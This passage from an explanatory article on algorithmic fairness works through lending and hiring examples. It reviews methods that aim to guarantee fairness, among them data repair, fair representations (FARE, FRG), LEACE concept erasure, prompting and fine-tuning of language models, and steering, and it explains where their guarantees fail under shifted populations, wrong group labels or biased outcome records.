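To find out whether data need repair, Feldman and colleagues try to predict the protected attribute from the other inputs. They measure the balanced error, which is the average of the two groups' error rates. If every possible predictor has a balanced error above

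1/2 − β/8

then no model that approves at least a share β of the disadvantaged group can have an impact ratio of 0.8 or less. The lender approves 43% of group 2, so the limit is 44.6%. Guessing "group 1" for everyone the model approves and "group 2" for everyone else has a balanced error of 41.5%, which is consistent with the model's impact ratio of 0.72.

This test has two weaknesses. It requires the best possible predictor, but a developer can try only some of the possible predictors. The limit also depends on how selective the later model is. For a model that approves 5% of the disadvantaged group, the limit rises to 49.4%, so even a very weak relationship between the inputs and the group can lead to a violation.

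In the experiments, repair raised the impact ratio above 0.8 on all three datasets, but the loss of usefulness varied widely. Feldman and colleagues measured usefulness as one minus the balanced error in predicting the true label. On Adult, full repair lowered it from about 74% to 72%. On German Credit, with age as the protected attribute, it fell from about 72% to 50%, no better than guessing.

### Adding records

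In 2025, Scarone, Viola and colleagues, in *A Principled Approach for Data Bias Mitigation*, proposed balancing the labels by adding real records. They measure the imbalance with a quantity called Uniform Bias:

1 − (share of the group with a label) / (share of everyone with that label)

For good borrowers in the lender's group 2, this is 1 − 0.40/0.533 = 0.25, so the group has 25% fewer good borrowers than it would have at the overall rate. Their algorithm calculates how many records to add to bring this figure close to zero for every group and label. For the lender, it would add 25 defaulters to group 1 and 28 good borrowers to group 2, making the share of good borrowers 53.3% in group 1 and 53.1% in group 2.

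Scarone and colleagues prove that the algorithm balances the dataset, that rounding to whole records causes only a small error, and that the overall share of each label stays the same apart from rounding error. The theorems cover any number of groups, including combinations such as non-white women, and labels with more than two values. On the COMPAS data, with groups defined by sex and race and three levels of risk, perfect balance would require 182,394 extra records, three times the size of the dataset. Accepting small rounding errors reduces this to 11,621.

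These results all concern counts in the dataset. As with reweighing, a model that predicts repayment perfectly would still approve 60% of group 1's future applicants and 40% of group 2's. Scarone and colleagues trained six types of model on balanced and unbalanced versions of three datasets. They reported accuracy, precision and recall but not the gaps between groups, so the experiments don't show whether balancing made the models fairer. They also appear to have tested each model on records from its own version of the data, so good accuracy on a balanced version may not carry over to ordinary applicants.

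A lender would also have to find the extra people. Scarone acknowledges in AIhub's *A principled approach for data bias mitigation* (2026) that the method assumes suitable new records are available.

### A bound for every later model

Some pre-processing methods have theorems about predictions, but each theorem covers only one model. *Impact of Data Processing on Fairness in Supervised Learning* (Khodadadian, Ghassami and Kiyavash, 2021) shows how to change an existing classifier's inputs to minimise its violation of equalized odds at a given level of error. The result assumes that the data distribution is known, and it doesn't carry over to other classifiers.

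Fair representation learning aims to cover every later model. A data producer trains an encoder, a function that turns each record into a representation, and gives customers only the representations. Suppose an encoder simply assigns each applicant to one of four cells, with these frequencies:

| Cell | Group 1 | Group 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
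| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

A later model receives only the cell, so however complicated it is, it can only choose a probability of approval gᵢ for each cell. If pᵢ and qᵢ are the frequencies of cell i in groups 1 and 2, the model's demographic parity gap is

|Σ gᵢ(pᵢ − qᵢ)|

To favour group 1 as much as possible, the model approves everyone in the cells where group 1 is more common and refuses everyone in the cells where it is less common. The gap is then the sum of the positive differences, here 0.1. Favouring group 2 as much as possible gives the same gap, because both columns of frequencies add up to 1 and the positive and negative differences therefore cancel out. The largest possible gap is half the sum of all the differences, ignoring their signs:

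½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ| = ½ (0.1 + 0 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1

This quantity is called the total variation distance between the groups' representations. The same argument works for continuous representations, with an integral in place of the sum. The bound is exact because some model always reaches it. In the example, a model that approves only cell 1 accepts 40% of group 1 and 30% of group 2.

The distance also determines how well anyone can guess an applicant's group from the representation. The best guess has a balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy in the two groups, of

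½ + ½ × total variation distance

or 55% in the example. A representation that makes the group hard to guess therefore also limits the gap of every later model.

The bound applies only to the demographic parity gap. For equal opportunity, the producer would have to compare the representations of people who would repay, which requires labels for every task customers might have. The bound also fails if a customer adds other information about applicants, such as their group.

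A low limit can also reduce accuracy. A perfect model of the lender's applicants would have a gap of 0.20, because 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2 would repay. If the representation limits the gap to 0.10, the error rates in the two groups must add up to at least 0.10, whatever model the customer uses.

### Why a defeated adversary proves little

For most encoders, nobody can calculate the total variation distance. A neural network typically gives every applicant a slightly different representation, so each cell would contain one person and the groups in a sample would never overlap. The distance calculated from the sample would be 1 even if the true distance were zero.

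A common alternative is adversarial training, in which the developer trains a second model, the adversary, to predict the protected attribute from the representation, and trains the encoder to make that prediction less accurate. If the best possible adversary had a balanced accuracy of 50%, no later model could have a demographic parity gap. But any particular adversary gives only a lower bound on the distance. If its balanced accuracy is 55%, the distance is at least 0.10. If it is 50%, the bound is zero, which holds for every representation.

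The adversary may be too weak to predict the group. In the example where income and debts together reveal the group, a model that compares the two would identify everyone's group, but logistic regression would do no better than chance because neither attribute is related to the group on its own.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, found this problem in neural networks that classify text. They used adversarial training to remove demographic information about the writers, and the adversary's accuracy fell to chance. But a new classifier, trained after this training on the representations of the same texts, predicted the writers' attributes substantially better than chance. This happened across several tasks, attributes and datasets, and they advise against relying on adversarial training to remove such information.

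One likely reason is that the encoder keeps changing during training, so the adversary never fully adapts to its latest version. A classifier trained later uses a fixed representation and can train for as long as necessary. If such a classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 60%, for example, some later model could have a gap of at least 0.20. The logical problem applies to any encoder, although text encoders have changed a great deal since 2018. Linear concept erasure, which the next section covers, solves it for linear classifiers only.

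Other methods limit mutual information, a measure of how much the representation reveals about the protected attribute. Khodadadian and colleagues point out that this measure can be misleading when one group is small. If a group makes up 1% of the population, the mutual information can't exceed about 0.08 bits, even if a model refuses everyone in that group and approves everyone else. With two groups of equal size, the same gap in approval rates would give 1 bit.

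Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *FARE*, reviewed earlier methods with theoretical bounds and concluded that none gave a certificate a data producer could use in practice. Many of the bounds contain a quantity, such as the optimal adversary's accuracy or the mutual information, that developers estimate without accounting for the error. Others hold only for certain data distributions, for some types of later model, or on average over many samples.

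### FARE calculates the best adversary cell by cell

Jovanović and colleagues solve the problem by restricting the encoder to a small number of cells, as in the example with four. Their method, FARE, uses a decision tree to form these cells. Everyone in the same leaf gets the same representation, made up of the leaf's median or most common values. An ordinary tree chooses splits that separate the labels, but FARE also favors splits that keep the groups mixed within each leaf, and a setting controls the balance between the two.

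One tree built from US census data on income had six cells. One cell contained everyone over 24 with at least a bachelor's degree and a job in management, business or science. A model that used these six cells was 75.1% accurate and had a gap of 0.005 between men and women.

With so few cells, many people share each one, and FARE can estimate how well the best adversary would do. It calculates the certificate in three steps:

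1. It uses the training data to bound each group's share of the population.
2. It uses a second set of records to find, for each cell, an upper limit on how well anyone could guess the group. The limit comes from the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a proportion.
3. It uses a third set to estimate how common each cell is and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. The result is an upper limit S on the best adversary's balanced accuracy, and the certificate is 2S − 1.

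Each step uses part of the total failure probability, which Jovanović and colleagues set to 5%. The certificate is finite-sample and distribution-free. It holds for any later model and task, as long as the records are independent draws from one population and the model uses only the representation.

The certificate can still be much larger than the true limit. Suppose the two groups in the four-cell example are equal in size, the observed frequencies match the table, and the three steps get 1%, 3% and 1% of the failure probability. The true limit is 0.10, and the certificates would be approximately:

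| Records in each of the three sets | Certificate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.19 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.11 |

More cells would preserve more information about applicants, but each would contain fewer people, which makes the certificate looser.

Jovanović and colleagues tested one of FARE's representations on health insurance data with age as the protected attribute. A small neural network had an accuracy of 79.3% and a gap of 0.262, and the certificate was 0.391. They then trained 24 other classifiers on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible. Some had larger gaps than the original network, but all stayed below the certificate. A lender that plans to use only one model would get a tighter bound by testing that model directly. The looser certificate is useful when the producer of the representation can't control which models others will train on it.

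The margin was even larger in tests of FARE's representations on five new tasks, each predicting a different group of medical conditions. When Jovanović and colleagues chose the most accurate model with a measured gap of at most 0.05, the certificates ranged from 0.12 to 0.57. With a limit of 0.20, they ranged from 0.48 to 0.73. A small measured gap on one task is therefore little evidence of how large the gap could be for the worst model trained on the same representation.

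FARE found a model with a gap of at most 0.05 for all five tasks, while three other methods did so for four, three and one. But when the limit was 0.20, FARE was less accurate than the best alternative on every task, by between 0.5 and 5.6 percentage points. The restriction to a few cells reduced accuracy less on the tasks the encoder was designed for, where FARE's most accurate models were at most 1.5 percentage points less accurate than a model trained on the original data.

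### FRG assumes that it has the best adversary

FRG, by Luo and colleagues, lets users choose the tolerance and the failure probability in advance, which FARE does not. It also allows neural encoders with continuous representations. Like a Seldonian algorithm, FRG trains a candidate on one part of the data and tests it on another, but its candidate is an encoder.

Once the encoder is fixed, FRG trains a new adversary to predict the protected attribute from the representations. It then treats the adversary's guesses as loan decisions and uses the test records to calculate an upper bound on their demographic parity gap. The encoder passes if this bound is within the tolerance.

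Luo and colleagues justify this by proving that, for yes-or-no predictions and two groups, the demographic parity gap equals

|Cov(Ŷ, A)| / Var(A)

where A is coded as 0 or 1. The variance of A doesn't depend on the model, so the later model with the largest gap is the one whose predictions have the strongest covariance with group membership. If the adversary is optimal, its gap is the largest that any later model can have, and a bound on it covers them all.

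The theorem assumes access to this optimal adversary, but in practice FRG uses a trained model that may be weaker. Suppose the tolerance is 0.08 and the trained adversary has a gap of 0.05, with an upper bound of 0.07, so the encoder passes. If a better adversary could reach 0.12, later models can exceed the tolerance, and a larger test sample wouldn't reveal this because it would only bring the bound closer to 0.05. The failure probability δ covers sampling error in the test but not a weak adversary. FARE doesn't need to assume an optimal adversary because it computes the best guess for every cell.

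FRG's test is still much better evidence than an adversary's failure during joint training. The new adversary works against a fixed encoder, as the later classifier did in Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, so it can find information that the encoder hid only from the adversary used in joint training. Luo and colleagues also considered theoretical upper bounds from earlier work, which would not require an optimal adversary, but found them too loose to be practical.

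The experiments compared FRG with six other methods on Adult, a Californian income dataset and the health insurance data. For each tolerance, every method was trained 20 times on randomly drawn training sets, with δ set to 0.1. Each dataset had two or three tasks, one of which was to predict the protected attribute.

| Method | Approach | Results |
|---|---|---|
| FRG | Tests a new adversary | Within the tolerance in at least 90% of trials |
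| FARE | Restricts the encoder to a few cells | Within the tolerance with high probability on all three datasets, but usually less accurate than FRG |
| ICVAE | Penalises mutual information | Usually within the tolerance on Adult and health data, with more violations when predicting the protected attribute |
| LAFTR, LMIFR, FCRL, CFAIR | Adversarial training, information limits or balanced error | Often exceeded the tolerance, even on the task used to tune them |

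The methods in the last row had met the tolerance on validation data, so their violations on test data suggest overfitting. Violations became more common at smaller tolerances and when the task was to predict the protected attribute. Luo and colleagues report that each of the six alternatives either exceeded the tolerance in at least 10% of trials or predicted less accurately than FRG. FRG returned an encoder in at least 90% of trials, so it didn't achieve its results by regularly failing to return one.

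Twenty trials are too few to confirm a failure probability of 10%, though. A method that never exceeds the tolerance in 20 independent trials could still have a true failure rate as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The trials also measured the gap only for the later models that Luo and colleagues trained, so they can't rule out a larger gap under a stronger adversary. FARE's certificates cover such an adversary, but in these experiments the certified bounds were often several times larger than the target tolerance.

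## Debiasing language models

FARE's certificate covers any model that bases its decisions on a small number of cells. Most of the definitions behind the theorems don't fit language models, which take text of any length and write text in reply.

### Why the classifier theorems don't carry over

Suppose the lender asks a language model to write an assessment of each applicant. The demographic parity gap compares approval rates, so a person or a second model has to turn each assessment into a decision before the gap can be measured. A theorem about the language model doesn't cover mistakes in that step. Two assessments can also recommend the same loan but describe a woman and a man quite differently, and approval rates wouldn't show that difference.

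The inputs to a language model also make fairness harder to guarantee. Fairify proves fairness for given ranges of inputs such as age and working hours, but a prompt can be any text, and rewording it can change the answer. The lender can draw test data from its own applicants, but there is no agreed population of prompts for a general-purpose chatbot, and people keep finding new uses for it.

These problems largely disappear if the lender uses one fixed prompt, inserts each applicant's record and accepts only "yes" or "no". The language model is then a classifier, and the lender can bound its gap by testing it on held-out applicants, as with any other finished model.

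### Prompting

Prompt-based debiasing changes the instructions or examples in a model's prompt. No known theorem links the wording of a prompt to a limit on disparity, so prompting is a heuristic method.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, compared eight prompting methods with eight conventional ones, including equalized odds post-processing and reject-option classification. They wrote each record as a sentence, added 16 labelled examples and asked GPT-4o-mini for a prediction. The prompting methods differed in how they chose or relabelled the examples. "Balanced" examples, for instance, come half from the disadvantaged group, and half have the favourable label. These are some of the demographic parity gaps, averaged over three random splits of the data:

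| Data and protected attribute | No examples | Random examples | Balanced examples | Conventional methods, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, sex | 0.236 | 0.213 | 0.015 | 0.127 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.608 | 0.393 | 0.551 | 0.116 |
| Adult, sex | 0.262 | 0.145 | 0.156 | 0.108 |
| Credit default, age | 0.018 | 0.100 | 0.067 | 0.035 |

On COMPAS, balanced examples almost eliminated the gap between men and women but hardly reduced the gap by race. On the credit data, adding examples made the age gap several times larger. A good result for one protected attribute is therefore weak evidence that the method will work for another.

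Across all six tasks, the conventional methods had a 48% smaller demographic parity gap on average and 11% higher accuracy. Almost two-thirds of the difference in the gap comes from COMPAS by race. Without that task, the reduction would be about 31%.

Stronger models didn't change the result. On Adult, the average gap between men and women after prompting was 0.207 for GPT-5, 0.246 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.156 for DeepSeek-v3.2 and 0.231 for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, all larger than the conventional methods' 0.108. The difference may have changed with newer models.

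Earlier studies reported better results for prompting, partly because they used test sets with equal numbers of people for each combination of group and label. With GPT-4o-mini on Adult, the average demographic parity gap between men and women was 0.074 on such a test set and 0.162 on a random sample. Some of this reduction comes from the balancing itself, because if half of each group has a high income, a perfect model selects half of each group and has no gap. On the original data, it would select more men than women. The equal opportunity gap doesn't depend on the mix of labels, and it was about the same on both test sets, at 0.093 and 0.089.

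### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples, so it can use all the lender's records instead of 16. In principle, the theorem of Agarwal and colleagues applies to a fine-tuned classifier, but its allowance for sampling error is too large to be useful if the model can memorise its training records.

Li, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and the smaller open model Qwen2.5-7B, both on the original training data and on data changed to reduce bias. Fine-tuning on the changed data gave a demographic parity gap 42% smaller on average than prompting did. But fine-tuning was not significantly fairer than the conventional methods in any of 18 comparisons.

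The benefit also depended on the model. Correlation tuning, one of the data changes, reduced GPT-4o-mini's gap by race on COMPAS from 0.432 to 0.117, but reduced Qwen2.5-7B's only from 0.229 to 0.206. Another data change reduced GPT-4o-mini's gap between men and women on Adult to 0.017, but accuracy fell from 87% to 79%, not much higher than the accuracy of predicting a low income for everybody. Each fine-tuning experiment used a single split of the data, so these figures don't show how much the gap would vary with new training records.

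### Linear concept erasure

A developer can also leave the prompt and the model's weights alone and edit the numbers that the model computes. A language model turns text into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a classifier can use as its input. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, edit embeddings so that a linear predictor, which computes a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant, can't use them to predict a protected attribute. They prove that three conditions are equivalent:

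- No linear predictor of the attribute has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss.
- The mean embedding is the same in every group.
- Every number in the embedding has zero covariance with group membership.

Embeddings that meet these conditions are linearly guarded. Equal group means are provably enough. For a convex loss, a linear predictor does at least as well if we replace each person's embedding with their group's mean. If all the means are equal, the predictor then gives everyone the same output, so it can't beat the best constant guess.

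LEACE makes the means equal with the formula

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X])

W rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the part related to the group, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. With two groups, the edit removes only one direction. Belrose and colleagues prove that no other linear edit, with or without an added constant, achieves linear guardedness with a smaller mean squared change.

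Four people with two-number embeddings are enough to show what the theorem leaves open:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ × x₂ | Score: x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Group 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −3 |
| Group 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Group 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Both groups have a mean embedding of (0, 0), so the data are already linearly guarded and LEACE changes nothing. But the product x₁ × x₂ is positive for everyone in group 1 and negative for everyone in group 2, so a nonlinear predictor, such as a small neural network, can identify the group every time.

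Even a linear classifier can treat the groups differently. The score in the last column has a mean of −1 in both groups, as the theorem requires. But if the lender approves everyone with a positive score, it approves half of group 1 and nobody in group 2, a demographic parity gap of 0.5. Linear guardedness equalises mean scores but not approval rates, so it has the same weakness as the surrogate constraints used in training.

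Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, prove a bound on the approval gap, or demographic parity gap, under a stricter condition. If the groups are equally large and no linear rule with a threshold can guess the group with accuracy above ½ + ε, the gap for any such rule is at most 2ε. In the example, the best linear rule correctly guesses the group for three people out of four, so ε is 0.25 and the bound is 0.5, which equals the gap above.

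### Classifiers with several outputs

This bound covers only yes-or-no decisions. A classifier that computes a linear score for each of four outputs and chooses the highest can give each of the four people in the example a different output. Anyone who sees the output then knows the person's group.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested this by using RLACE, an earlier linear method, to remove gender from BERT embeddings of short online biographies. They then built classifiers to reveal as much about gender as possible, and those with four to eight outputs recovered it almost perfectly. Ordinary classifiers that chose between two professions revealed much less. The experiment shows that a classifier with several outputs can undo the protection, but not how often one trained for a normal task would do so.

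Retraining the classifier can also undo much of the benefit. Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to BERT embeddings of the same kind of biographies and measured the typical gap in true positive rates between women and men across professions. With an existing profession classifier, LEACE reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they retrained the classifier on the edited embeddings, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158.

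"LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form" also applies LEACE at every layer of text-generating language models. The theorem then holds for linear predictors at each layer, but it doesn't bound any disparity in the text because the layers are nonlinear. The tests removed information about parts of speech, not gender or race.

### Recovering the attribute with a neural network

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information LEACE leaves in image embeddings, using face photos, 85 pairs of attributes and four image models. Its measure, AUROC, is the chance that a predictor ranks a random person with the attribute above a random person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

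| Predictor after LEACE | Data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Used to fit LEACE | 0.5 |
| Linear | New | 0.538–0.554 |
| Small neural network | New | 0.863–0.903 |

The first row follows from the theorem, so it isn't evidence that the attribute is gone. The second row shows that even the linear guarantee is only approximate on new data, because LEACE estimates the means from a sample. The results are for image models, but the theorem is the same for text.

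He and colleagues also prove that linear erasure has a drawback when the protected attribute is related to the task. Suppose that, in both groups, a score averages 1 for people who would repay and 0 for those who would default. Because 60% of the lender's group 1 and 40% of group 2 would repay, the group averages are 0.6 and 0.4. LEACE has to make these averages equal, so it must either remove the linear information about repayment or make average scores differ between people in different groups who have the same label, which could create an equal opportunity gap.

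They found this cost in chest X-rays, where patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube. Erasing linear information about the tube with LEACE reduced a linear classifier's AUROC for the diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731. A modified version of LEACE, which equalises the means separately for patients with and without the diagnosis, reduced it only to 0.865. After either version, a neural network could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis (AUROC about 0.77).

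### Nonlinear erasure

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide an attribute from every nonlinear predictor without destroying other information, unless the developer knows in detail how the data are generated. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, call the problem largely open. They train a projection to make the groups' distributions match, but nothing guarantees that training succeeds. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, write that existing methods remain vulnerable to nonlinear predictors and propose their own, Obliviator.

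*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) gives conditions for complete erasure. Its method trains an encoder whose output, combined with the protected attribute, should be enough to reconstruct the original embedding. If the output is independent of the attribute, no predictor of any kind can recover the attribute from it. If the reconstruction is also perfect, the output keeps all the other information. But the theorem assumes that this other information is unrelated to the attribute, and training may not achieve independence or perfect reconstruction.

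On BERT embeddings of biographies, a new classifier predicted gender with about 56% accuracy after erasure, close to chance, while profession accuracy was about 74%. With Obliviator, profession accuracy was only 56% to 61% at a similar level of erasure. As with adversarial representations, however, one classifier's failure doesn't bound how much information a better one could recover. Simai and colleagues write that concept erasure is "not a fairness guarantee".

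### Steering

Steering changes a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, to push its outputs in a chosen direction. Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, look for the smallest change that makes the data "ideal". On ideal data, the classifier with the lowest expected cost is exactly fair, whatever the relative costs of different mistakes. For a single feature with a normal distribution for each combination of label and group, the data are ideal for equal opportunity exactly when three things match across the two groups:

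- the difference between the means of defaulters and good borrowers, divided by the standard deviation of good borrowers
- the ratio of the two standard deviations
- the ratio of good borrowers to defaulters

The lender's data fail the last condition because the ratio is 1.5 in group 1 and 0.67 in group 2. Reweighing the data first could make these ratios equal.

If the lender instead applies the ideal data's best classifier to the original data, its equal opportunity gap is at most √(8D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two distributions differ. This bound is loose, allowing a gap of 0.28 when D = 0.01. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.05 requires D to be no more than about 0.0003. The fairness result also assumes that the distributions are normal and known, and that the classifier is the best possible.

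Sharma and colleagues applied their method to Llama-2 7B embeddings of biographies. It reduced the gap in true positive rates between women and men for every profession, and often matched or outperformed LEACE, with similar accuracy. They also steered Llama-3 8B to write more joyful film reviews, and used their method to bring the joyfulness of horror reviews up toward that of comedy reviews. A moderate adjustment helped, but too large an adjustment made the steering less effective. Both results are empirical, and the theorem doesn't cover the generated reviews.

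### Certifying a distribution of prompts

QuaCer-B, a method by Isha Chaudhary and colleagues, provides a bound on bias in free text, but only for a chosen distribution of prompts. It tests for counterfactual bias, where a model's response changes in a biased way when only the group in the prompt changes. The user defines the distribution and draws random sets of prompts that are identical except for the group. The model answers them, and a detector judges whether the answers to each set show bias. The share of biased sets in the sample gives a confidence interval for the share in the whole distribution.

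A recruiter could use the same kind of test on a model that screens job applications. The recruiter might draw 50 CVs at random from its own applicants, make two copies of each, one with a typical woman's name and one with a typical man's name, and ask the model whether to offer an interview. If the model makes the same decision on both copies of every CV, the recruiter can be 95% confident that swapping the names would change at most 5.8% of decisions. With 1,000 CVs and no changes, the limit would be 0.3%.

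The bound doesn't cover a different prompt, other kinds of jobs or applicants from another population. Even within the chosen distribution, it limits only how often bias occurs, so a rare prompt could still produce a biased answer every time. For free text, the bound also depends on the detector. If the detector misses half of all biased answers, a limit of 5.8% on detected bias allows a true rate of almost 12%.

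As with individual fairness, a small effect of names doesn't guarantee a small demographic parity gap.

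## What happens when the assumptions fail

More data reduces sampling error and fairness overfitting, but it doesn't help if a theorem's assumptions are false. If the data describe the wrong population, the wrong groups or the wrong outcome, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. A weaker guarantee sometimes still holds, but it requires information the original theorem didn't need.

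### A changed population

Suppose a lender's model approves these shares of its applicants:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 40% | 50% |
| 30 and over | 60% | 50% |

If half the applicants of each sex are under 30, the model approves 50% of women and 50% of men, so the demographic parity gap is zero. Then the lender starts advertising on social media, and 80% of its applicants are under 30. The same model now approves 44% of women and 50% of men. The gap is 0.06, so a guarantee with a tolerance of 0.05 no longer holds, although its proof was correct for the old population.

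Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, study changes of this kind. They assume that one attribute, here age, becomes more or less common, while everything else stays the same among people who share a value of that attribute. The lender can then calculate the new gap from its old records by giving each one a weight. For women, the weight is the new share of women in an age group divided by the old share, which is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for women under 30 and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for older women. If the records include 50 women of each age group, the model approves 20 of the younger women and 30 of the older ones, and the weighted approval rate is

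(1.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 30) / 100 = 44%

Giguere and colleagues prove that such weighted averages are correct on average for the new population. Their method, Shifty, is a Seldonian algorithm that uses the weighted records in its final test. It needs only the new proportions, not data from the new population. A user who doesn't know the proportions can give a range for each, and Shifty uses the worst bound within those ranges. If the lender expects between 40% and 80% of applicants to be under 30, the worst bound is the gap of 0.06 at 80%, plus an allowance for sampling error.

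A wider range is safer but makes the test harder to pass. Weighting also makes the estimate less precise. In the example, the weighted estimate from 100 women is about as precise as an estimate from 74 unweighted records.

Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on the Adult data, where race was the protected attribute and the share of women changed, and on the Brazilian student data, where sex was the protected attribute and the racial composition changed. They report that models from earlier methods, including ordinary Seldonian algorithms and Fairlearn, sometimes exceeded the fairness limits after the change, while Shifty's models did not. Shifty rarely failed to return a model, and with enough data its models were as accurate as those from methods without a guarantee.

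These tests favoured Shifty because the researchers created each change by resampling the data in a way that satisfied the theorem's assumptions, and real changes may not satisfy them. If a recession makes young women less likely to repay, or the advertisements attract a different kind of young applicant, weighting by age won't correct the estimate. The version they tested also uses a t-test, so its guarantee is only approximate. For other kinds of population change, their review found methods that aim to keep models fair, but none with a high-confidence guarantee.

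A change in the size of the protected groups themselves does less damage. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, define a fair model as one whose overall approval rate stays stable when the mix of groups changes. In the lender's original table, the model approves 60% of group 1 and 43% of group 2. If group 2 makes up a share π of the applicants, the overall approval rate is

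0.60 − 0.17π

The overall rate can change by at most 0.17, the demographic parity gap, when π goes from 0 to 1. A bound on the gap therefore limits how much it can change. Taturyan and colleagues use this to develop a training method whose guarantees hold for any mix of groups, as long as the distribution within each group stays the same.

Under this condition, however, the demographic parity gap doesn't change, which makes it hard to accept their claim that changes in group shares are the main cause of bias when a model moves to a new population. Group shares do matter for constraints that compare each group with the overall rate, like the one in Agarwal and colleagues' method. If the gap is 0.09 and group 2 makes up a third of the applicants, its approval rate is 0.06 below the overall rate. If its share falls to a tenth, the difference grows to 0.081.

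### Wrong or missing group labels

Lenders and employers often don't know people's race or sex, and some guess it from names or addresses. Suppose a lender records 20 members of group 2 as group 1 and 20 members of group 1 as group 2. Then a tenth of the people recorded as group 1 and a fifth of those recorded as group 2 are misclassified. If the mistakes are unrelated to who gets a loan, the recorded approval rates are 58.3% and 46.4%. The gap appears to be 0.12 instead of 0.17.

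In this case the lender can correct the estimate. If e₁ and e₂ are the shares of wrong labels in the two recorded groups,

true gap = recorded gap / (1 − e₁ − e₂)

which gives 0.119/0.7 = 0.17. To guarantee a true gap of at most 0.10, the lender would have to test the recorded gap against a tolerance of 0.07.

The formula fails if the mistakes are related to the decisions. Suppose the lender guesses group membership from addresses, and members of group 2 with high incomes tend to live in areas where most people belong to group 1. Then many of the group 2 members whom the lender approves are recorded as group 1. The formula also fails if the lender uses a different threshold for each recorded group, because someone with the wrong label gets the wrong threshold.

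A much weaker bound still holds. In the example, the mistakes leave the group sizes unchanged, so each group's true approval rate can differ from the recorded one by at most its share of wrong labels. The true gap is therefore at most

recorded gap + e₁ + e₂

or 0.42 in the example. This is too loose to be useful, so the lender would need better labels. It could ask a random sample of applicants which group they belong to, which would also show how common the mistakes are. For equal opportunity, the lender needs the error rates among people who would repay.

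In 2020, Pranjal Awasthi, Matthäus Kleindessner and Jamie Morgenstern gave conditions under which equalized odds post-processing still reduces the disparity when group labels are imperfect. Showing that the disparity falls does not bound how much remains, and Giguere and colleagues list this work among approaches without guarantees.

If group labels are missing, a test covers only the people who reported their group, and they may differ from the rest. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) found in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* that about 60% of 3.4 million job applicants screened by the vendor pymetrics had no recorded race.

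### Biased outcome records

Equal opportunity and equalized odds compare a model's decisions with recorded outcomes. If the records are biased, a model can satisfy both requirements and still be unfair.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women work for a company, and 50 of each do their job well. Managers rate all 50 of these men as good but only 30 of the women, because they overlook 20 who work part-time. The company wants to use these ratings to train a model for hiring. Compare a model that reproduces the ratings with one that correctly identifies everyone who does the job well:

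| | Reproduces the ratings | Identifies good workers |
|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 50 | 50 |
| Women selected | 30 | 50 |
| True positive rates by the ratings, men and women | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| False positive rates by the ratings, men and women | 0%, 0% | 0%, 29% |
| True positive rates by actual performance, men and women | 100%, 60% | 100%, 100% |

The first model satisfies equalized odds exactly according to the ratings, but it rejects 20 of the 50 good women. The second model makes no mistakes, but it appears to favour women because the 20 part-time workers are rated as poor performers. A method that enforces equalized odds might reject them to remove this apparent bias. A larger sample or a smaller failure probability wouldn't help, because the calculation uses the wrong outcome.

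An equal opportunity guarantee can still hold when some records are wrong. If managers never rate a poor worker as good, and the good workers they overlook are a random sample of all good workers in the group, the true positive rate is the same whether it is calculated from the ratings or from actual performance. An equalized odds guarantee fails under the same conditions because the overlooked workers are recorded as poor, which distorts the false positive rates. In the example, the equal opportunity guarantee also fails, because the model has part-time status as an input and learns to reject part-time workers.

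Without this condition, but if managers still never overrate anyone, each group's true positive rate can be wrong by as much as the share of good workers whom managers overlook, which is 40% for women. The company could estimate this share by asking independent assessors to rate a random sample of workers. The company could also use demographic parity, which doesn't depend on outcome records but would ignore any real difference in performance between the groups.

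Biased records can also reinforce themselves. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, they record more crime there, even if no more crime takes place. A model trained on these records may then recommend more patrols there. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu et al.) cites work on this feedback loop in predictive policing.

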